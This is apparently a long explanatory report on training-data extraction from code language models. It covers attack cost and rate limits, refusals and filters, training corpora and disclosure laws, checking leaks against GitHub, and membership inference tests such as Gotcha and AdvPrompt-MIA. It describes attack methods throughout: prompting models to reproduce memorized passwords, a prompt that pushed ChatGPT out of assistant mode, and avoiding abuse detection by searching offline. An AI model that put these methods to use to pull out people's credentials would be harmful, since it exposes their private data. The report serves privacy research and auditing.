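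These figures probably overstate the benefit to a real attacker. More and colleagues had the training data, so they could count one correct answer among many wrong ones as a success. An attacker who tries twenty prompts may get up to twenty different passwords and has to work out which is real. Pythia, unlike commercial models, was also not trained to follow instructions. Still, an attacker can query several commercial models that may share training data, because OpenAI and Anthropic each sell more than one at a time.

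The attacker cannot read the weights, see another customer's session or change how the model was trained. Some providers used to let customers fine-tune their models, which would have given an attacker a limited way to alter one. OpenAI has closed fine-tuning to new users, and GPT-6 Astra doesn't support it. An attacker could publish code and hope that a future model is trained on it, but that attack would have a different threat model.

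### What a few thousand queries cost

Suppose an attacker sends 3,000 queries, each with a 500-token prompt and a 500-token answer. At the standard prices that OpenAI and Anthropic list, the total is small:

| Model | Price per million tokens (input / output) | Cost of 3,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | $72 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $72 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 / $10 | $18 |
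| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.90 |

Reasoning can raise the cost considerably, because providers charge for reasoning tokens. If each answer used an extra 5,000 of them, the bill for either of the two most expensive models would rise from $72 to $672.

Rate limits would hardly slow this attacker. On the lowest paid tier, OpenAI allows 5,000 requests and a million tokens a minute for GPT-6 Astra, so the attacker could finish 3,000 queries of this size in about three minutes. According to More and colleagues, the lowest tier allowed 500 queries a minute for GPT-4 in September 2024. OpenAI applies its limits to organizations and projects, not to individual users, and slows down customers whose traffic rises too quickly.

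The price protects the data less when the attacker already knows some of the training code. In the earlier example, an attacker with the cleaned-up billing file had a 90% chance of producing the password in 45 attempts, which would cost about $1.08 on GPT-6.2 Astra without the extra reasoning. An attacker with no training code who wanted to generate a hundred billion tokens at random, on the scale of the tests by Nasr and colleagues, would pay $4 million for the output alone, or $50,000 on GPT-6 Luna.

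An attacker may worry more about being detected than about the cost of queries. Zhao and colleagues warn that repeated queries can trigger a provider's abuse detection, and designed their method to do most of its searching offline. Anthropic also requires 30 days of data retention for Claude Fable 5.2, so queries to it leave a record.

### Refusals and filters

A deployed product has several safeguards that can keep a memorized string from reaching the user. The model may have learned in training to decline requests for private data, or to write a placeholder where a password should go. Separate software may then inspect the request or the answer. OpenAI's classifiers check GPT-5.6's answers for cybersecurity and biology misuse as the model writes, and can pause an answer for several seconds or block it. Anthropic's classifiers can decline requests to Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can have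 some declined requests sent automatically to an older model, whose answers are not evidence of what Fable 5.2 has memorized.

Neither company presents these classifiers as a defense against extraction, but a long run of requests for passwords could plausibly trigger a classifier meant to detect cyberattacks. OpenAI warns that its classifiers sometimes block legitimate work, which presumably includes some privacy audits.

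These layers make a failed test hard to interpret. If the bookseller's password never appears, the model may not have memorized it, it may have memorized it but refused to give it, or a filter may have removed it. The API labels refusals, which helps a little, but an editor may just show no suggestion. A test through the product measures what its users can get today. It doesn't measure what the weights contain, and a different prompt or a change to the filter could alter the result.

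### Memorized text from production models

Nasr and colleagues' attack on ChatGPT is the best-known evidence that a model's ordinary behavior can hide memorization. The model rarely reproduced training data in response to the usual prompts, but they found a kind of prompt that made it stop behaving like a chat assistant and produce training data at about 150 times the normal rate. They extracted more than 10,000 distinct memorized examples from GPT-3.5 Turbo with about $200 of queries. OpenAI's training data was not public, so they confirmed the matches against a large collection of web text.

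The attack needed only input-output access, without log probabilities. Zhao and colleagues cite its 2025 version as showing that text alone is enough to extract data from production chatbots. The attack is also strong evidence that a model isn't necessarily safe just because normal questions don't produce leaks.

The GPT-3.5 Turbo result is much weaker evidence about the bookseller, because Nasr and colleagues collected whatever came out, most of it ordinary web text, and did not try to obtain a particular string. The model is also several generations old, and providers have had years to block that kind of prompt. Zhao and colleagues report recovering partly hidden credentials from three newer deployed systems, including OpenAI models and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. So extraction from production systems has continued since GPT-3.5, though a few recovered credentials can't show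 how common it is.

### Looked up or remembered?

With coding agents, an attacker may be unable to tell whether a secret in the output came from the training data, a problem that hardly existed with Codex. GPT-6 Astra can search the web, open files and run commands if the developer gives it those tools. If an agent outputs `vK7quarry19Tmz4`, it may have memorized the password in training or found it in the bookseller's repository a few seconds earlier.

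An attacker may not care whether the agent looked the password up or had memorized it, but the difference matters to the bookseller. If the agent looked it up, anyone with a search engine could probably have found it too, and taking down every public copy would stop the leak. Removing those copies would not stop the leak if the password was memorized.

A researcher using the API can mostly avoid the problem by leaving the tools out of the request. If the test has to include web search, OpenAI's API can return the sources the model consulted, and its answers can include citations. Missing citations don't prove that the model produced a password from memory, because an agent may also have fetched a page with a command or read the password in a local file. For a finished product such as a coding agent, the safest approach is to cut off network access and give the agent an empty folder to work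 in.

Dates sometimes help show whether a secret came from the model's weights. OpenAI gives April 30, 2026 as GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff, roughly when its training data ends. If the bookseller first published the password in June 2026 and the model output it in July, the model almost certainly got it from a tool or the prompt. An older password could have come from the web or the weights, and most of the secrets that researchers test for are old ones from public repositories.

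## Why assume that the attacker knows some of the training code?

Ge and colleagues, like Niu and colleagues before them, justify the assumption of partial knowledge by the need for open-source code in training. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

1. A capable code model needs a vast amount of code.
2. Most of the code that a developer can get at that scale is public.
3. So the training corpus contains a lot of public code.
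4. Anyone can copy public code, so anyone can hold part of the corpus.

An attacker very likely knows some of the training code of every leading code model. This claim is weaker than it sounds, because anyone who has a sorting function that thousands of projects share already has part of the corpus.

### What an open corpus contains

The best evidence about what goes into a code corpus comes from The Stack v2, a published dataset. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li et al., 2024) describes how BigCode, an open research collaboration run by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, built the dataset and trained the StarCoder2 models on it. *How Much Do Code Language Models Remember?* (2025) puts the full dataset at about 67.5 terabytes and describes it as the largest open code dataset suitable for training a language model.

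BigCode took most of its code from Software Heritage, a non-profit organization that archives public source code, and started from every GitHub repository in the archive. The largest StarCoder2 model, with 15 billion parameters, trained on 913 billion distinct tokens:

| Source | Billion tokens | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Source code from repositories | 775.5 | 84.9% |
| Programming notebooks | 32.7 | 3.6% |
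| Scientific papers | 30.3 | 3.3% |
| Pull requests (proposed changes and their reviews) | 19.5 | 2.1% |
| Web pages about mathematics | 14.4 | 1.6% |
| GitHub issues (bug reports and discussions) | 11.1 | 1.2% |
| Stack Overflow questions and answers | 10.3 | 1.1% |
| Other | 19.5 | 2.1% |

The model trained on this material about four and a half times, for a total of 4.1 trillion tokens. Developers can check for their own code with BigCode's tool "Am I in The Stack". Lozhkov and colleagues also released the identifiers of the source files, so an attacker targeting StarCoder2 could hold nearly all of the source code it trained on.

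StarCoder2 shows that public code is enough to train a good model. In early 2024 its largest version matched or beat CodeLlama-34B, which is more than twice its size. A developer may not need public code, though, since large software companies also own a great deal of code. Yang and colleagues note that Amazon trained its CodeWhisperer assistant on both proprietary and open-source code. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers Gemini 3 Pro, lists data that the company "acquires or generates in the course of its business operations", but doesn't specify whether this includes code.

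The assumption that the attacker knows some of the training code requires only that developers train on public code, and several have confirmed that they do. It would hold even if they could manage without public code.

### What companies disclose

Microsoft has been the most specific about its training data. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Model Card* (2026), the company released this coding model in August 2026, and customers can buy access through GitHub. The *MAI Code 1.1 Flash Data Card* lists "GitHub public repositories" first among large public datasets, ahead of Wikipedia and the web archive Common Crawl. The *MAI Code 1 Flash Data Card* says that for the previous version, the company prioritized public repositories, technical PDFs and synthetic programming tasks. Google Cloud also tells its customers that the models in its products were trained on publicly available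 code.

OpenAI and Anthropic have disclosed less, even though two laws now require summaries of training data. California's AB 2013, in effect since January 1, 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. The summary must cover 12 items, including the datasets' sources or owners, the number of data points, the dates of collection and whether the data contains personal information. *California's AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), an alert from the law firm Goodwin, gives the full list.

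Goodwin points out that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic named a single dataset. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* fits on one page and doesn't mention code. It refers only to "trillions of tokens of textual, image, audio, and audiovisual content", so a reader couldn't confirm from it that OpenAI's coding models were trained on code. Both companies acknowledge that some of their data may include personal information, which Anthropic describes as "incidentally" present in data from the internet.

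California has few ways to get more detail from developers. The law doesn't define how detailed a high-level summary has to be, and according to a legal update on Mondaq, it sets no specific penalty for developers who don't comply. The AI company xAI has sued to overturn the law, arguing that it forces companies to reveal trade secrets.

Article 53(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act similarly requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the template, which is meant as "a common minimal baseline". It has separate sections for public datasets, private datasets, crawled websites, user data and synthetic data.

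Few companies published a summary at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, found only five after an exhaustive search that ended on January 12, 2026. The EU's AI Office could begin enforcing the rule on August 2, 2026, and many more summaries are now available. AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a tracker run from Trinity College Dublin, counts 80 summaries and another 46 models that appear to need one but have none. The lab grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness:

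| Model | Transparency | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 1.1 Flash (Microsoft) | C+ | C |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | C+ | D+ |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | C+ | C |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 / Fable 5.1 (Anthropic) | C | D+ |

The template asks which web domains a provider crawled. AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* reported that no provider had named specific websites. When asked to list its large public datasets, Google replied that they cover "various sectors such as educational, government, legal, and research sectors". Google mentions software code as a type of content but identifies no repositories.

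Better compliance would probably not give an attacker, or the bookseller, much more information. As Blankvoort and colleagues explain, the AI Act requires a summary that is comprehensive in scope rather than technically detailed, so a company could comply fully without making it possible to look up an individual file. The filings and data cards are good evidence that commercial corpora contain public code, but they don't establish that this code includes the bookseller's billing file.

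### Public files that never reach the corpus

Suppose the bookseller published the billing file on GitHub in 2022, with the password in it. BigCode's procedure for The Stack v2 shows that many things could have kept that file, or that version of it, out of the training data.

BigCode used a copy of the Software Heritage archive dated September 6, 2023, and took only the latest archived version of each repository's main branch. The source code portion of the corpus would therefore leave out a password that had been removed before that version or that appeared only on a side branch. The password could still enter the corpus through a pull request, such as one that deleted it, because BigCode included the changed lines as they stood before and after each change.

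BigCode also filtered files by licence and type. It kept files with a permissive licence or none, and left out those with a commercial licence or a copyleft licence, which requires derived works to stay open. It removed files that looked machine-generated, as well as JSON and YAML files of more than 512 lines. It sampled the remaining files in these two formats, which are common for settings, together with XML files, down to 8 gigabytes. The bookseller could also have asked for removal before November 20, 2023, but only 91 users and organizations had repositories removed this way, totalling 22,066 files.

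BigCode then removed near-duplicates, which matters a great deal to an attacker who holds a fork (someone else's copy of a repository) or an older version of a file. Its software compared files by their runs of five consecutive words. If *A* and *B* are the sets of runs in two files, their Jaccard similarity is the number of runs they share divided by the number in either:

J(*A*, *B*) = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

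BigCode used a similarity threshold of 0.7. A longer settings file of 200 different words has 196 runs of five. If the bookseller replaces the password in the middle of the file, five runs change. The old and new versions then share 191 runs out of 201, so their similarity is 0.95 and BigCode would normally keep only one of them. It preferred files from repositories with more stars (users' bookmarks) and forks, then those with the latest changes. It could therefore have kept a popular fork that still contained the password and dropped the bookseller's cleaned-up version, or the other way round. An attacker who has one version of a file can't assume that the model was trained on that version.

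After removing near-duplicates, BigCode cut the data further through its filters and by reducing the share of some languages. The losses varied enormously:

| Language | Files after removing near-duplicates (millions) | Files used in training (millions) | Share used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 56.9 | 56.2 | 99% |
| JavaScript | 108.9 | 66.9 | 61% |
| Java | 154.3 | 62.3 | 40% |
| HTML | 90.2 | 5.2 | 6% |
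| 32 popular languages together | 784.3 | 528.4 | 67% |

These figures help separate two claims that the argument for partial knowledge tends to merge: that the attacker has some of the training code, and that the particular file they care about is part of it. Suppose each public file had a two-in-three chance of being in the corpus, independently of the others. An attacker with ten files would then have a 99.998% chance of holding at least one training file, but the chance that the billing file was in the corpus would still be only two in three.

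Even if a file makes it into the corpus, its secrets may have been removed. BigCode ran a model called StarPII over the source code to redact names, emails, keys, passwords, IP addresses and user names. If StarPII caught the password in the billing file, an attacker could reproduce the rest of the file and still not get the password, because StarCoder2 never saw it there.

Commercial developers take similar steps but publish fewer details. Microsoft AI applied fuzzy deduplication across all the data sources for MAI Code 1.1 Flash at once, and Google reports deduplication and quality filtering for Gemini 3 Pro. Neither gives a threshold that would let an outsider work out which of two similar files was kept.

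An attacker can use a model's knowledge cutoff to rule out some newer files as training data, though not with certainty. Google gives January 2025 as the cutoff for Gemini 3 Pro but says that it may update its models later.

Synthetic data also weakens the argument, because an attacker can't find a program on GitHub if a company generated it internally. OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all report using synthetic data, and the more of it a corpus contains, the smaller the share an outsider can obtain. A synthetic program could contain a real password if the model that generated it had memorized one, though none of the companies reports how often this happens. An outsider has to test a commercial model to find out whether it was trained on a particular file.

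### Five kinds of partial knowledge

"Access to some of the training code" covers several kinds of knowledge, and some of them don't require any file from the corpus:

| What the attacker has | Example | What the attacker still lacks |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | The 2022 version of the billing file | Nothing, because the password is in it |
| A fork or another version | The same file with the password removed | The password |
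| The standard snippet for calling a service | Connection code from a database's manual | The password, the host name and anything else specific to the bookseller |
| A person's name | Mara Ellwood, from the company's website | The file and everything in it |
| The format of a key | Its length, opening characters and permitted symbols | The key and the text around it |

The cleaned-up version is the best case for an attacker who doesn't have the secret. It is probably also common, since the obvious response to finding a password in a file is to delete it from the current version.

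Even a perfect copy of the file may not match the text the model was trained on. BigCode joined the files of each repository in random order, so the text before the bookseller's password could have included any other file in the repository. Half the time, BigCode also added the repository's name and the files' paths. It rearranged about a quarter of the files so that the model learned to fill a gap from the text on both sides. For those files, the context also included the lines after the password. An attacker with the entire repository can try all of these arrangements, while one with a single file can try only some of them.

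The standard snippet is different because anyone can copy it from a manual without seeing the training corpus. The corpus probably contains many copies of it, so it counts as training code, but it doesn't point to any particular customer. A study that prompts a model only with standard snippets tests an attacker who needs no special knowledge. A successful extraction is more worrying in that case because far more people could repeat it.

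An attacker can also obtain names easily. Niu and colleagues built some of their prompts from templates with slots for the person's name, the language of the field labels and the social network whose user name they wanted. A name helps only if the model associates it with something private. "Mara Ellwood" occurs in few files and might lead to her email address, but a very common name could lead to any of thousands of people.

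The value of knowing a key's format depends on the service. *Detecting Hard-Coded Credentials in Software Repositories via LLMs* (Biringa and Kul, 2025) separates credentials with predefined patterns, such as Google API keys and Amazon's access key identifiers, from generic secrets, which are random strings with no standard form. Suppose a provider issues keys that begin with `kb_`, followed by 21 random letters and digits. Knowing this format lets an attacker discard most of a model's wrong answers at once, though it is useless for guessing a key, since there are 62²¹, or about 4 × 10³⁷, possibilities. Zhao and colleagues use the formats of particular providers to filter candidates in this way. A password such as `vK7quarry19Tmz4` follows no published format, so the attacker would have to judge it by the text around it.

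Ge and colleagues make a similar distinction in their library of prompt hints, which contains templates, such as an email field with the address left blank, and fragments, which are partial or complete values. To split a confirmed leak into the two, they hide one token at a time and measure how well CodeBERT, a separate code model, predicts it. The most predictable quarter of the tokens becomes the template and the rest become fragments. Any programmer could write most of the templates, but the fragments can come from real people's data, so an attacker who uses them starts with more than knowledge of public coding conventions.

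### Secrets and personal data in public code

Partial knowledge of the training code is of little use unless public code contains private data. Ge and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Meli and colleagues as evidence that public GitHub repositories contain credentials and personal identifiers, and more recent figures suggest that the problem persists. In 2025, GitGuardian counted thousands of secrets in the configuration files of a single protocol. Biringa and Kul note that MITRE, an American non-profit, ranked credentials written into code 18th on its 2023 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

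Even if few files contained secrets, the total would be large because the corpora are so big. If, hypothetically, one file in 10,000 contained a working secret, the 528 million files that StarCoder2 trained on in the 32 popular languages would include about 53,000 such files before redaction. BigCode chose to search its source code for six kinds of personal data, which suggests that it considered the problem widespread.

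The number of secrets exposed in public code can't be taken as the number in a training corpus. A scanner that reads a repository's entire history will find passwords that The Stack v2 left out because it took only the latest version. Copies of a leaked key can inflate a scanner's total, while deduplication removes many of them before training. Some of the secrets will also have stopped working by the time anyone extracts them. The count of exposed secrets is only a rough indication of how many could enter a corpus, and it doesn't show how many a model has memorized.

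Personal data is even harder to count because scanners can't detect whether the person it identifies minds. A name and email address in a code comment may be there on purpose, as Mara Ellwood's were.

### Private code in the same corpus

The argument for partial knowledge covers only the public part of a corpus. In their threat model, Yang and colleagues assume that an attacker can get only certain portions of the training data, because the model's owner may have added private code. They recommend that developers include more data that attackers can't access, since this makes membership inference harder. But this could make extraction more harmful, because the model would have more secrets to memorize, and the owners of those secrets may never learn that the code was in the corpus.

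It is unclear how much private code the leading models trained on. Niu and colleagues wrote in their threat model that the corpora of code models include both public and private code, but in their discussion of ethics they justified testing Codex by saying that OpenAI had collected its training data from public GitHub repositories. So for Codex, most of what looked like private code may have been public code that its owners later deleted or made private.

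Ordinary web crawling shouldn't pick up private repositories. Anthropic says that its crawler doesn't open password-protected pages and obeys websites' requests not to crawl them. Private code is more likely to come from the model developer's own projects, data it buys, or its customers. Google lists private third-party datasets among Gemini 3 Pro's sources, but says they cover education, science and mathematics and doesn't mention code. OpenAI says only that it works with third parties to access data.

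Customers' coding sessions are the route that most concerns a company like the bookseller. *Can You Trust Your Copilot?* (AL-Maamari, 2025) compared the mid-2025 policies of five providers of coding assistants. Four trained on code from consumer or free accounts unless the user opted out, and only Anthropic asked for permission first. Anthropic no longer seems to be an exception. According to Goodwin, the disclosures that OpenAI and Anthropic posted under the California law both list data from users who haven't opted out.

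GitHub's policy since April 2026 follows the same pattern for individual Copilot accounts. But Microsoft doesn't train on data from Copilot Business and Enterprise customers, according to *MAI-Code-1-Flash* (2026), a post by the team behind Microsoft's code editor, Visual Studio Code. Microsoft plans to improve the model with "aggregated usage signals" from consumer plans. If these are totals, such as how often users accept a suggestion, they would carry much less risk than the code itself, but the post doesn't define the term.

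Google similarly trains on people's chats with the Gemini app, with consent where the law requires it, but promises never to train its models on prompts and answers from Gemini in Google Cloud. So whether a settings file ends up in a training corpus could depend on which account an employee used. AL-Maamari also found that four of the five providers left it to users to keep passwords and keys out of their prompts.

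Developers may take less care in private repositories because they don't expect strangers to read them. Biringa and Kul recount that in 2016 hackers found login credentials in a private area of GitHub and used them to steal the data of 57 million Uber customers and drivers. The incident shows that private repositories can contain working credentials, although it didn't involve a language model. If a model memorized credentials like these from a coding session, an outsider would have no public copy of the surrounding code to use as a prompt.

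The outsider might still be able to approximate it. Programmers reuse their habits, so a company with one public project and one private project may lay out the settings files the same way in both. An attacker could take the bookseller's public inventory tool, change `inventory` to `billing` in the settings file, and have a plausible guess at the text before a password in the private project. The guess could be wrong in many small ways. It would also be useless unless the private file had entered the corpus through someone's coding session, which the attacker cannot check beforehand.

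## How can a real leak be told from an invented or coincidental one?

Suppose a commercial model fills in the bookseller's settings file with `vK7quarry19Tmz4`. An outsider can't search the training corpus for that string, and can't tell from the string alone whether the model memorized it or made it up.

Niu and colleagues therefore used public GitHub code as a substitute for Codex's training corpus, and Ge and colleagues did the same for newer models. Both teams counted an output as a confirmed leak only if a search found it on GitHub and human reviewers agreed it was real.

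### The GitHub match rule

The two teams followed roughly the same procedure:

1. Software discards unlikely candidates. Niu and colleagues used membership inference for this. Ge and colleagues used a second language model, which rejected placeholders and badly formed values.
2. A search of public GitHub code counts how often each remaining candidate occurs. Niu and colleagues searched for the first ten tokens of the output, and Ge and colleagues for the full string or a distinctive part of it.
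3. Candidates with 1 to 100 matches stay in.
4. Two of the authors read the matching files and decide whether the string is real personal information.

The lower limit removes strings that nobody can trace to a source, and the upper limit removes strings too common to be secret. Niu and colleagues call the limit of 100 conservative and say that an auditor could choose another.

The rule would treat four possible completions of the billing file as follows:

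| Output | Origin | Matches | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| `vK7quarry19Tmz4`, still in one public fork | Memorized | 1 | Goes to the reviewers |
| `vK7quarry19Tmz4`, after every public copy has gone | Memorized | 0 | Dropped |
| `rT4harbor62Qwn8` | Invented | 0 | Dropped |
| `your_password_here` | Common placeholder | Thousands | Dropped |

A memorized password with no remaining public copy looks the same as an invented one. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell the two apart without the training data, so they don't know how many of Codex's outputs were invented.

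The reviewers reject most of what the search finds. In the Codex test, 124 of 2,560 outputs reached the reviewers, who confirmed 43. For the GPT models that Ge and colleagues tested, the search found an average of about 302 candidates per model, and the reviewers confirmed about 106. They confirmed roughly three-quarters of the email addresses but only one in seven of the names.

Ge and colleagues also reran Codebreaker, an earlier extraction method that relies on automated checks alone. Only 46 of its 151 candidates with 1 to 100 matches passed human review. They warn that automated checking can inflate leak counts because it accepts synthetic examples and harmless placeholders that happen to occur on GitHub.

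A reviewer who opens a matching file can often tell whether a phone number belongs to a real person, but not whether the model learned the number there or made up the same one. Judging that requires estimating how likely an accidental match is.

### How likely is an accidental match?

Suppose that a type of string has *M* equally likely values and that public code contains *N* random examples of it. An invented value will then have *N*/*M* accidental matches on average, and the chance of at least one is about

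1 − e^(−*N*/*M*)

Finding a model's output birth date in public code is, on its own, almost no evidence of a leak. Eighty years contain about 29,220 dates, so if public code contained a million birth dates, each possible date would occur about 34 times on average. Almost any date a model made up would have a match, and the number of matches would usually fall within the permitted range of 1 to 100. Even with only 100,000 birth dates in public code, an invented one would have a 97% chance of matching.

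A random key of 32 hexadecimal characters has 16³², or 2¹²⁸, possible values. If public code contains a million such keys, the chance that a key invented by the model matches one of them is about 3 in 10³³. This holds even if the model's inventions aren't random, as long as software generated the public keys at random and the model invented its key without knowledge of them.

Names and email addresses fall between these extremes. The following table assumes a million public examples of each type:

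| Type of string | Possible values | Average accidental matches |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date within 80 years | 29,220 | 34 |
| Full name, from 1,000 first names and 10,000 surnames | 10 million | 0.1 |
| Email address made of such a name and two digits, at one of five large providers | 5 billion | 0.0002 |
| Random 32-character hexadecimal key | 3.4 × 10³⁸ | 3 × 10⁻³³ |

The figures for names and addresses are too low, because some names are far more common than others. A model that makes up a person tends to pick a common first name and surname, which many real people also have. An email address that joins two common names at a large provider may therefore well belong to someone. Unless the prompt already included Mara's name and the company's, `mara@kestrelbooks.example` would be much better evidence of a leak, because few files contain that domain.

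Several details that match the same record are much stronger evidence of a leak than one. On the same assumptions, an invented name and birth date have about a three in a million chance of both matching one of a million public records. If a model outputs a name, phone number and street address that all occur together in one file, the match is unlikely to be a coincidence.

Birth dates make up 15 of the 43 leaks that Niu and colleagues confirmed, so coincidental matches could affect their total. In 14 of the 15, the date belonged to someone other than the person in the prompt, which they call an indirect leak. If the prompt names one identifiable person, an invented date has a 1 in 29,220 chance of matching that person's birth date, but the chance is far higher if a match with anyone's birth date counts.

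A coincidental match is less likely in this test than it is for a bare date, for two reasons. First, the search used ten tokens, so it usually included some text around the date, and only 20 of the 148 birth-date outputs that passed the first filter had 1 to 100 matches. Second, Niu and colleagues found that indirect leaks tended to come from the same file as the person in the prompt. If that file listed 50 people, an invented date would match one of them only about 0.2% of the time. However, many of their prompts used common first names such as "James", which occur in many files, and their definition of an indirect leak doesn't require the two people to share a file. Some of the 14 may be real leaks, but the published evidence isn't enough to tell how many. Excluding all 14 leaves a total of 29.

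For a random key, the calculation rules out coincidence, but the matching string could still be an example from a manual or a key that never worked. Tests on credentials therefore also filter strings, for instance by randomness and repetition.

### Is the confirmed count a lower bound?

Both teams describe their counts as lower bounds, mainly because owners may have deleted or changed files since the model trained on them. GitHub's search can also miss code that is still public. Ge and colleagues label candidates they can't verify as "potential" leaks and leave them out of their count.

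The procedure also misses some real leaks. If 300 people had copied the bookseller's repository, the password would have too many matches, and the rule would discard it as common text. A search for the exact string also misses an address that the model reproduced with one misspelt word. And the rule can't confirm leaks from private code, because that code has no public match.

Other errors make the count too high. Besides coincidences, there are at least four:

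- **Sample data.** Programmers fill their tests with fictitious people, and a reviewer may take a well-made one for real. The model may have memorized the record, but it exposes nobody.
- **Echoes of the prompt.** Some of the hints that Ge and colleagues put in their prompts are complete values, and none of the checks they describe removes values that the model copied from a hint.
- **Published model output.** People upload code that a model wrote, along with its invented test data. If a model often makes up the same phone number, that number may have several matches on GitHub although it was never in the training corpus.
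- **Web lookups.** A coding agent with internet access may have found the string a moment earlier.

An experiment by Ge and colleagues limits how many leaks could be echoes of hints in the prompts. When they removed the library of hints, they still recovered about 57 of the 99 leaks in their reference set, so those 57 can't be copies of hints. The other 42 or so may be echoes, or the models may have needed realistic hints to produce anything specific. Without the library, the models also refused 58% of requests, up from 35%.

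The number of real leaks among a model's outputs is the confirmed count, minus the false confirmations, plus the leaks that the procedure missed. The confirmed count is therefore a lower bound only if the missed leaks outnumber the false confirmations, and neither team measured either number. Treating it as a lower bound is reasonable for long random keys, as long as the reviewers exclude sample keys and echoes, but has little support for birth dates.

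### What would a good control look like?

A model can't have memorized a string first written after its training cutoff. Researchers could therefore search for the model's outputs in two equally large samples of public code, one from before the cutoff and one from after it. Matches in the later sample would show how often the procedure accepts a string the model didn't memorize.

If 60 of 1,000 outputs matched the earlier code and 45 matched the later code, only about 15 of the 60 matches would be evidence of memorization. Random keys should produce almost no matches in the later code. Neither team reports a comparison like this.

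Researchers would have to remove any string in the later sample that also occurs in an earlier file, because people often publish old code in new repositories. They would also have to turn off the model's web access.

An easier control would be to mix randomly generated dates, names and addresses with the model's outputs and put them all through the same search, without telling the reviewers which are which. If the reviewers confirmed 10% of the random dates and 12% of the model's, they would have little reason to call the model's dates leaks. Meeus and colleagues made a similar comparison for whole functions by testing an earlier version of a model, from before it was trained on the code in question.

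### Membership inference as a filter

Membership inference might seem to solve the problem, but Niu and colleagues used it only to reduce the number of outputs that people had to read. They adapted an existing method, BlindMI, which doesn't require the attacker to train a second model:

1. Compute the perplexity of each output.
2. Provisionally label a band of outputs as members, meaning that they came from the training data, and the rest as non-members.
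3. Move one output at a time from the non-members to the members, and keep the change if it makes the two groups more different.
4. Stop when no move increases the difference.

For Codex, the starting band ran from the 20th to the 60th percentile of perplexity. It left out the lowest values because ordinary, well-structured code often has lower perplexity than a memorized random password.

Niu and colleagues couldn't check the filter on Codex, so they tested it on CodeParrot, a code model with public training data. They prompted the model with 120 code sequences from that data, ten times each, and repeated the experiment five times with new prompts. From each output they used the ten-token stretch with the lowest perplexity. The filter kept 89% of the stretches that were members of the training data, but only 16% of the stretches it kept were members.

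The share of members before filtering shows how little the filter achieved. It follows from the published rates, which imply roughly these numbers for every 1,000 sequences:

| | Members | Non-members | Total | Share of members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 145 | 855 | 1,000 | 14.5% |
| Kept | 130 | 682 | 812 | 16.0% |
| Discarded | 15 | 173 | 188 | 8.0% |

The filter kept 89% of the members, while discarding the same number of sequences at random would have kept 81%. The advantage was also small for two other models. On StarCoder, the filter kept 78% of the members and 68% of all sequences. On PolyCoder, it did barely better than chance, keeping 72% of the members and 70% of all sequences.

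Niu and colleagues consider the filter a success because it saves work and discards few real leaks. This is fair for CodeParrot, where reviewers would have had about a fifth less to read. But an output that passes the filter is hardly more likely to be memorized than one picked at random. The evidence for the 43 confirmed leaks comes almost entirely from the GitHub matches and the human review.

### Gotcha and the share of training data known

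Later tests do much better in some settings. Researchers usually compare tests by AUC, the probability that a test gives a randomly chosen member a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Gotcha, Yang and colleagues' test, reached an AUC of 0.98 on CodeGPT, a small open model they had fine-tuned on 12,934 Java files. It correctly identified 95% of the members and wrongly flagged 10% of the non-members. Ranking by perplexity alone reached an AUC of only 0.58. The attacker in these results knew 20% of the fine-tuning data and trained a surrogate model on it.

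The benefit of knowing more training data depended on the surrogate:

| Surrogate | AUC with 10% of the data known | AUC with 20% known |
|---|---|---|
| CodeGPT, the same model as the target | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| 12-layer Transformer | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| LSTM | 0.77 | 0.81 |

With GPT-2 as the surrogate, the attack performed worse when the attacker knew more. Yang and colleagues then ran 240 experiments across six target models to see what affected the share of members that the attacker identified. The share of known data explained only 0.7% of the variation by itself. The choice of surrogate explained 43%, and the combination of the two explained another 54%. An attacker who knows part of the corpus but can't imitate the target well may gain little from this kind of test.

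Gotcha's flags would also be less reliable in a realistic search for leaks. Yang and colleagues used equal numbers of members and non-members, so about 90% of the files that Gotcha flagged would be members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, then at the same error rates only about 9% of the flagged files would be members.

Gotcha also relies on comparing the model's output with the true continuation of the code, which an attacker looking for an unknown password doesn't have. Without the true continuation, its AUC fell to 0.83. The Java dataset also contained few long secrets, because its creators had replaced every string of more than 15 characters with an empty one.

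### Tests on larger models

Gotcha didn't transfer well to a larger model. *Effective Code Membership Inference for Code Completion Models via Adversarial Prompts* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that Gotcha reached an AUC of only 0.56 to 0.58 on Code Llama 7B, compared with 0.95 to 0.97 for the paper's own test, AdvPrompt-MIA.

AdvPrompt-MIA makes 11 altered versions of a piece of code that still do the same thing, for example by renaming a variable or adding a loop that never runs. If the model has memorized the code, its completions should stay nearly the same across these versions, and they should vary more if it hasn't. A classifier learns the difference from examples the attacker knows. When the attacker knew 5% of the fine-tuning data, the classifier's AUC was 0.79. It rose by about 0.05 for each further 5% up to 20%, then levelled off.

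These results come from fine-tuned models, which were trained on a small dataset in several passes. Most public code enters a commercial model during pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, when a file may appear only once among hundreds of millions. Jiang and colleagues leave pretraining to future work.

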